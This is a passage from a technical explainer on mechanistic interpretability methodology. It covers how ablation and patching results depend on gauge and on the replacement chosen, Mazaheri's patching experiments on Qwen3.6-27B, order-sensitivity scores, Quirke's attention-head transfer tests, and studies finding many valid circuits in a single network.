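| Fall in $D$, third donor | −1 | 6 | B | Yes |

The result of setting a head's output to zero depends on the gauge here, even though zeroing is a real intervention. In the published weights, zeroing removes A's constant, but after the shift it leaves that constant in the output bias. Moving −6 instead of 4 would raise $a$ to 11 and put A ahead of B even in this test. The rescalings in Kim's audits do not affect a zeroed head, so they would not have revealed this dependence. Replacing the output with an average or a donor's value avoids it, because the constant cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.

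The first donor gives B no effect because B's output there is the same as on the original prompt. Averaging the results from the three donors gives falls of 1 and 4, the same as using the average output, because $D$ is linear in each head's output. In a real network the two calculations can differ.

Choosing logits or probabilities doesn't affect the ranking for a single prompt, since a larger logit difference always means a higher probability of "Rome" relative to "Paris". Over several prompts, however, switching between them can reverse the ranking of components, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Suppose removing one head lowers $D$ from 11 to 7 on one prompt and changes nothing on another, while removing a second head changes nothing on the first prompt and lowers $D$ from 1 to 0 on the other. The first head has the larger average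 effect on logits, 2 against 0.5. But the second has the larger average effect on probability. If we compute probabilities over only the two answers, removing the first head lowers the probability of "Rome" by less than 0.001 on its prompt, while removing the second lowers it from 0.73 to 0.50.

No ranking of A and B holds in every row of the table, so the team has to drop or qualify the original claim. Using an invariant quantity, it could report that replacing B's output with its average lowers the margin of "Rome" four times as much as doing the same to A, and that one donor in three gave the opposite order. That result favours studying B. The zero replacement is right for an engineer who plans to delete a head from the published weights without adjusting any bias, because it predicts the effect of that deletion. The original credits show only that A ranks higher under the halving rule,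 with a reference of zero, in the published weights.

### Choosing the replacement

In Mazaheri's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, some results depended on the donor prompt. One task required the model to track objects that change places. He replaced the outputs of 42 components, one at a time, with their values from a donor prompt, and tested whether the lens readout moved towards the donor's answer. A random seed determined which prompts he paired.

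In Mazaheri's patching experiment, four pairing seeds gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 statistically significant components, but only 14 were significant under all four. A study that used only one of these pairings would have reported 7% to 64% more components than those 14. Mazaheri writes that he knows of no earlier patching work that reports this sensitivity to pairing.

Ten of the twelve components that were significant under some pairings but not others were individual heads in layer 39 with small effects, between 0.001 and 0.005 in percentile rank. Head 17, for instance, was significant under two of the four pairings, with effects between 0.0012 and 0.0036. Head 15 had larger effects, between 0.0058 and 0.0094, and was significant under all four. Results for the residual stream and for whole attention blocks were stable.

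Requiring a pass under all four pairings is strict. If a component has a real effect with a 70% chance of being detected under each pairing, and the four results are independent, it passes all four only 24% of the time. Being among the 14 components that passed is therefore good evidence that a component matters, but a component outside the list may still have a small effect. The range of its effects across pairings is more informative than the number of pairings it passes.

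A patch can also produce the predicted answer by chance. In the language task used for the lens measurements, the model chooses among four letters, and Mazaheri predicts which wrong letter it will give if a patch transfers the donor's language. A patch that breaks the computation and leaves the model guessing at random will produce that letter a quarter of the time. Since the unpatched model seldom gives it, comparing the patched and unpatched runs shows an apparent effect of about 0.25 even though the patch transferred nothing. One of his runs produced six false positives this way. He now subtracts the average rate of the other wrong letters, which random guessing would raise by the same amount.

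The effect also depends on the number of positions patched. Patching the residual stream at the final token alone raised the rate of the predicted letter by 0.025, which was within the noise. Patching twelve positions raised it by 0.34 but also lowered accuracy on the original task to 55%. Part of the larger effect therefore comes from overwriting the model's own computation.

Mazaheri also compared zero with an average over the other prompts for the same task. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 50 prompts per task.

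| Replaced at layer 39 | Replacement | Name the language | Give the language's letter | Look for a question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Average | −60 | −12 | +8 |
| Residual stream | Zero | −44 | −64 | −50 |
| MLP output | Average | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| MLP output | Zero | 0 | 0 | −22 |

When the average is used as the replacement, the residual stream appears to hold something that the two language tasks need and the question-mark task does not. Replacing with zero instead lowers performance on all three tasks, and the letter task drops more than the naming task, although it drops much less with the average. This is probably because the average removes what differs between the prompts for a task but keeps what they share, such as the form of the answer, while zero removes both. Any claim that a component is "necessary" should therefore include the replacement used.

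Replacing an activation with a donor's value tests whether that value can bring a particular different answer with it. At layer 39, patching the stream raised the rate of the donor's predicted letter by 0.30 to 0.40 over that of the other wrong letters, across three pairings. Replacing the activation with zero or an average could not have tested this, because neither predicts a specific wrong answer.

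### Order-sensitivity scores

A ready-made score for fragile results would save the work of rewriting a model and repeating each measurement. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (Chang and Chang, 2025) proposes two scores for a related purpose. They are meant to predict where reordering a model's operations, or making a harmless edit to its input, will change the output. The Wilson loops of the title are a way of measuring curvature in gauge theory by following a path around a closed loop.

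The commutator score runs two modules $A$ and $B$ on a batch of inputs $X$ in both orders:

$$\Delta_{A,B} = \lVert A(B(X)) - B(A(X))\rVert.$$

If $A$ doubles a number and $B$ adds 1, an input of 3 gives 8 in one order and 7 in the other, so the score is 1. The curvature score compares two routes by which a small change at position $j$ can reach position $i$ in the next layer. One route moves between positions first and then up a layer, and the other goes up first:

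$$\kappa = \lVert T^{\text{layer}}_{i,\ell}\,T^{\text{attn}}_{i\leftarrow j,\ell} - T^{\text{attn}}_{i\leftarrow j,\ell+1}\,T^{\text{layer}}_{j,\ell}\rVert.$$

Each $T$ is a matrix of derivatives, either for passing up through a layer or for moving between positions by attention.

The paper describes planned experiments but reports no measured results. It identifies its plotted curves as placeholders and acknowledges a flaw in an earlier attempt to prove gauge invariance. However, some properties of the scores follow from algebra.

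Rotating the residual stream of an RMSNorm model does not change $\kappa$ if the analyst computes the derivatives exactly, since a rotation preserves the norm of the difference. Rewriting the weights inside a head does not change it either. In a LayerNorm model, an analyst can make a layer add the same extra, input-dependent amount to every coordinate. This amount does not affect later layers, but $\kappa$ includes it unless the analyst subtracts the mean first.

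The commutator score $\Delta$ also depends on the scale of the residual stream. Rescaling the whole stream by 10, the kind of gauge change that can spoil a tuned lens, multiplies $\Delta$ by 10, so the suggested threshold of 0.10 does not mean the same thing across models. A larger batch also raises $\Delta$, because the norm sums squared differences over all inputs.

$\kappa$ can be high even when two operations commute. Suppose all four derivatives are single numbers, which always commute. If the layer derivatives are 1.2 at position $i$ and 1.5 at position $j$, and both attention derivatives are 0.5, the routes give 0.60 and 0.75. The score is 0.15, above the suggested threshold of 0.12, only because the layer derivative differs between the two positions. Similarly, heads within one layer read the same input and add their outputs, so running one on the output of the other creates an order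 that the model does not have.

Neither score can replace the audit. Rescaling a head's queries and keys can reverse a ranking by gradient norm, but both scores stay the same because the head's effect on the stream doesn't change. In linear attention, the halving rule gives different credits under the two orders of multiplication, but these scores would be the same for both because the forward values are equal. At most, a small commutator suggests that swapping two successive blocks would change the activations little on inputs like those in the batch. Swapping the blocks and comparing the logits is a more direct test because it includes the effect of the later layers.

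### Equal readouts with unequal effects

Rescaling the stream does not change the Jacobian lens ranks in Mazaheri's experiments, but those ranks poorly predict how a patch affects the answer. On 80 pairs of prompts, he patched the residual stream at layer 39, the attention output at that layer, and head 15's part of that output. The donor's language rose in the lens by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 respectively on a logarithmic scale, all within 12% of one another. The effects on the model's preference for the donor's letter over the other wrong letters were 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35, which differ by up to a factor of 7.4.

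The difference is just as clear in the answers. Patching the stream made the model switch to the predicted letter in 29 of the 80 pairs. Patching the attention output did so in one pair, and patching head 15 in none. Within each type of patch, the correlation between the size of the lens shift and the effect on the answer was only 0.08 to 0.27.

To test whether the effect comes from several components together, Mazaheri patched all 14 attention and MLP outputs from layer 36 to layer 42 at once. This raised the rate of the predicted letter by only 0.025, compared with 0.425 when patching the stream at layer 42. The test is not conclusive, because outputs taken from another run may not fit together in the patched one.

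The content that the lens picks out has some effect on the answer. When Mazaheri removed the donor language's lens vector from the patched stream at layer 39, the rate at which the model gave the predicted letter fell by 0.11 to 0.19. Removing an equally large component in a random direction had almost no effect. This test also involves a choice of convention, because adding a constant vector to the unembedding changes the direction of every lens vector. Repeating the test with a centred unembedding would show whether the result depends on that constant.

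These results are a reason to report a readout and an intervention side by side. A lens shift shows that a concept has become more readable, but claiming that the model used the concept requires a measured change in the answer after the intervention.

### From importance to a role

Showing that an attention head matters does not establish what it does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested claims about what attention heads do in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, dates, clock times and properties of digits.

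Quirke separates four findings that researchers often combine: removing an attention head damages the behaviour, a simple classifier can decode the task from the head's activation, restoring the original activation repairs the damage, and moving the activation into another prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation there.

In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to clock-time questions by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. On the other kinds of prompt, the drop was at most 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing that head. A researcher might conclude from this evidence that the head triggers the addition of times.

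Quirke then patched that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. But patching in an activation from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.338. The patch therefore seems to transfer a broad mixture of information about the source prompt, with no sign that it transfers addition in particular.

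Quirke tested representative heads and sets of heads for transfer, and none passed, although eight of them had met the other three criteria. For some, such as a head for digit questions in Llama, the patch had almost no effect, and for others the control moved the score about as much as the patch did.

These failures do not rule out a transferable state, which might exist in the larger models where this method could not detect it, or in components that Quirke did not test. In a positive control on Qwen, a vector known to carry a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. In another control, on a small model trained for the purpose, a similar intervention overrode an explicit instruction in only one of three training runs. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations.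 Quirke also selected the heads by zeroing them, and another replacement value might have selected different ones.

The experiments show that the first three findings together do not guarantee the fourth. In the worked audit, replacing B's output with its average would support the claim that B matters for "Rome", but not the label "capital city head", even if every gauge change left the result the same.

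### More than one valid circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network that reproduces some behaviour. Even with the weights and the tests fixed, a network may contain many circuits that pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, while another checks for "first but not second" or "second but not first".

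The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The team ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such assignments on average.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' internal variables. In the causal test for a match, changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons in the network had to produce the same output every time. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 perfect matches.

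In further networks, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction was no longer significant beyond four gates.

These counts probably overstate the real disagreement. Adding a neuron with no effect to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and the team counts the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations. But neither reason explains why two different algorithms both succeed in one network. The networks are also tiny, though size alone does not remove the problem. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the team searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

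All these explanations describe a single set of weights, so the gauge is not the reason there are several. Recovering the same circuit after rewriting the model therefore does not show that it is the only one. Such tests can support the claim that a circuit is sufficient for XOR, but the claim that it is how the network computes XOR also requires ruling out the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is to predict or control behaviour. It matters more when a safety case depends on which algorithm the model runs, because two algorithms that agree on every tested input may differ on others.

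Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by asking the narrower question of whether two models share an algorithm, without having to identify it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the hidden states of one model's variants are closer to each other than to those of the second model. They measure closeness by how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other, so a rotation of the stream should not count as a difference. The score is near 1 if the two models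 are indistinguishable by this measure and near 0 if they are clearly different.

On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies that found one algorithm in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. However, the method needs a circuit as a starting point, because the analyst has to know which components are safe to alter. If a model has many valid circuits, the analyst would have to repeat the comparison with several of them to see whether the score depends on which one is used.
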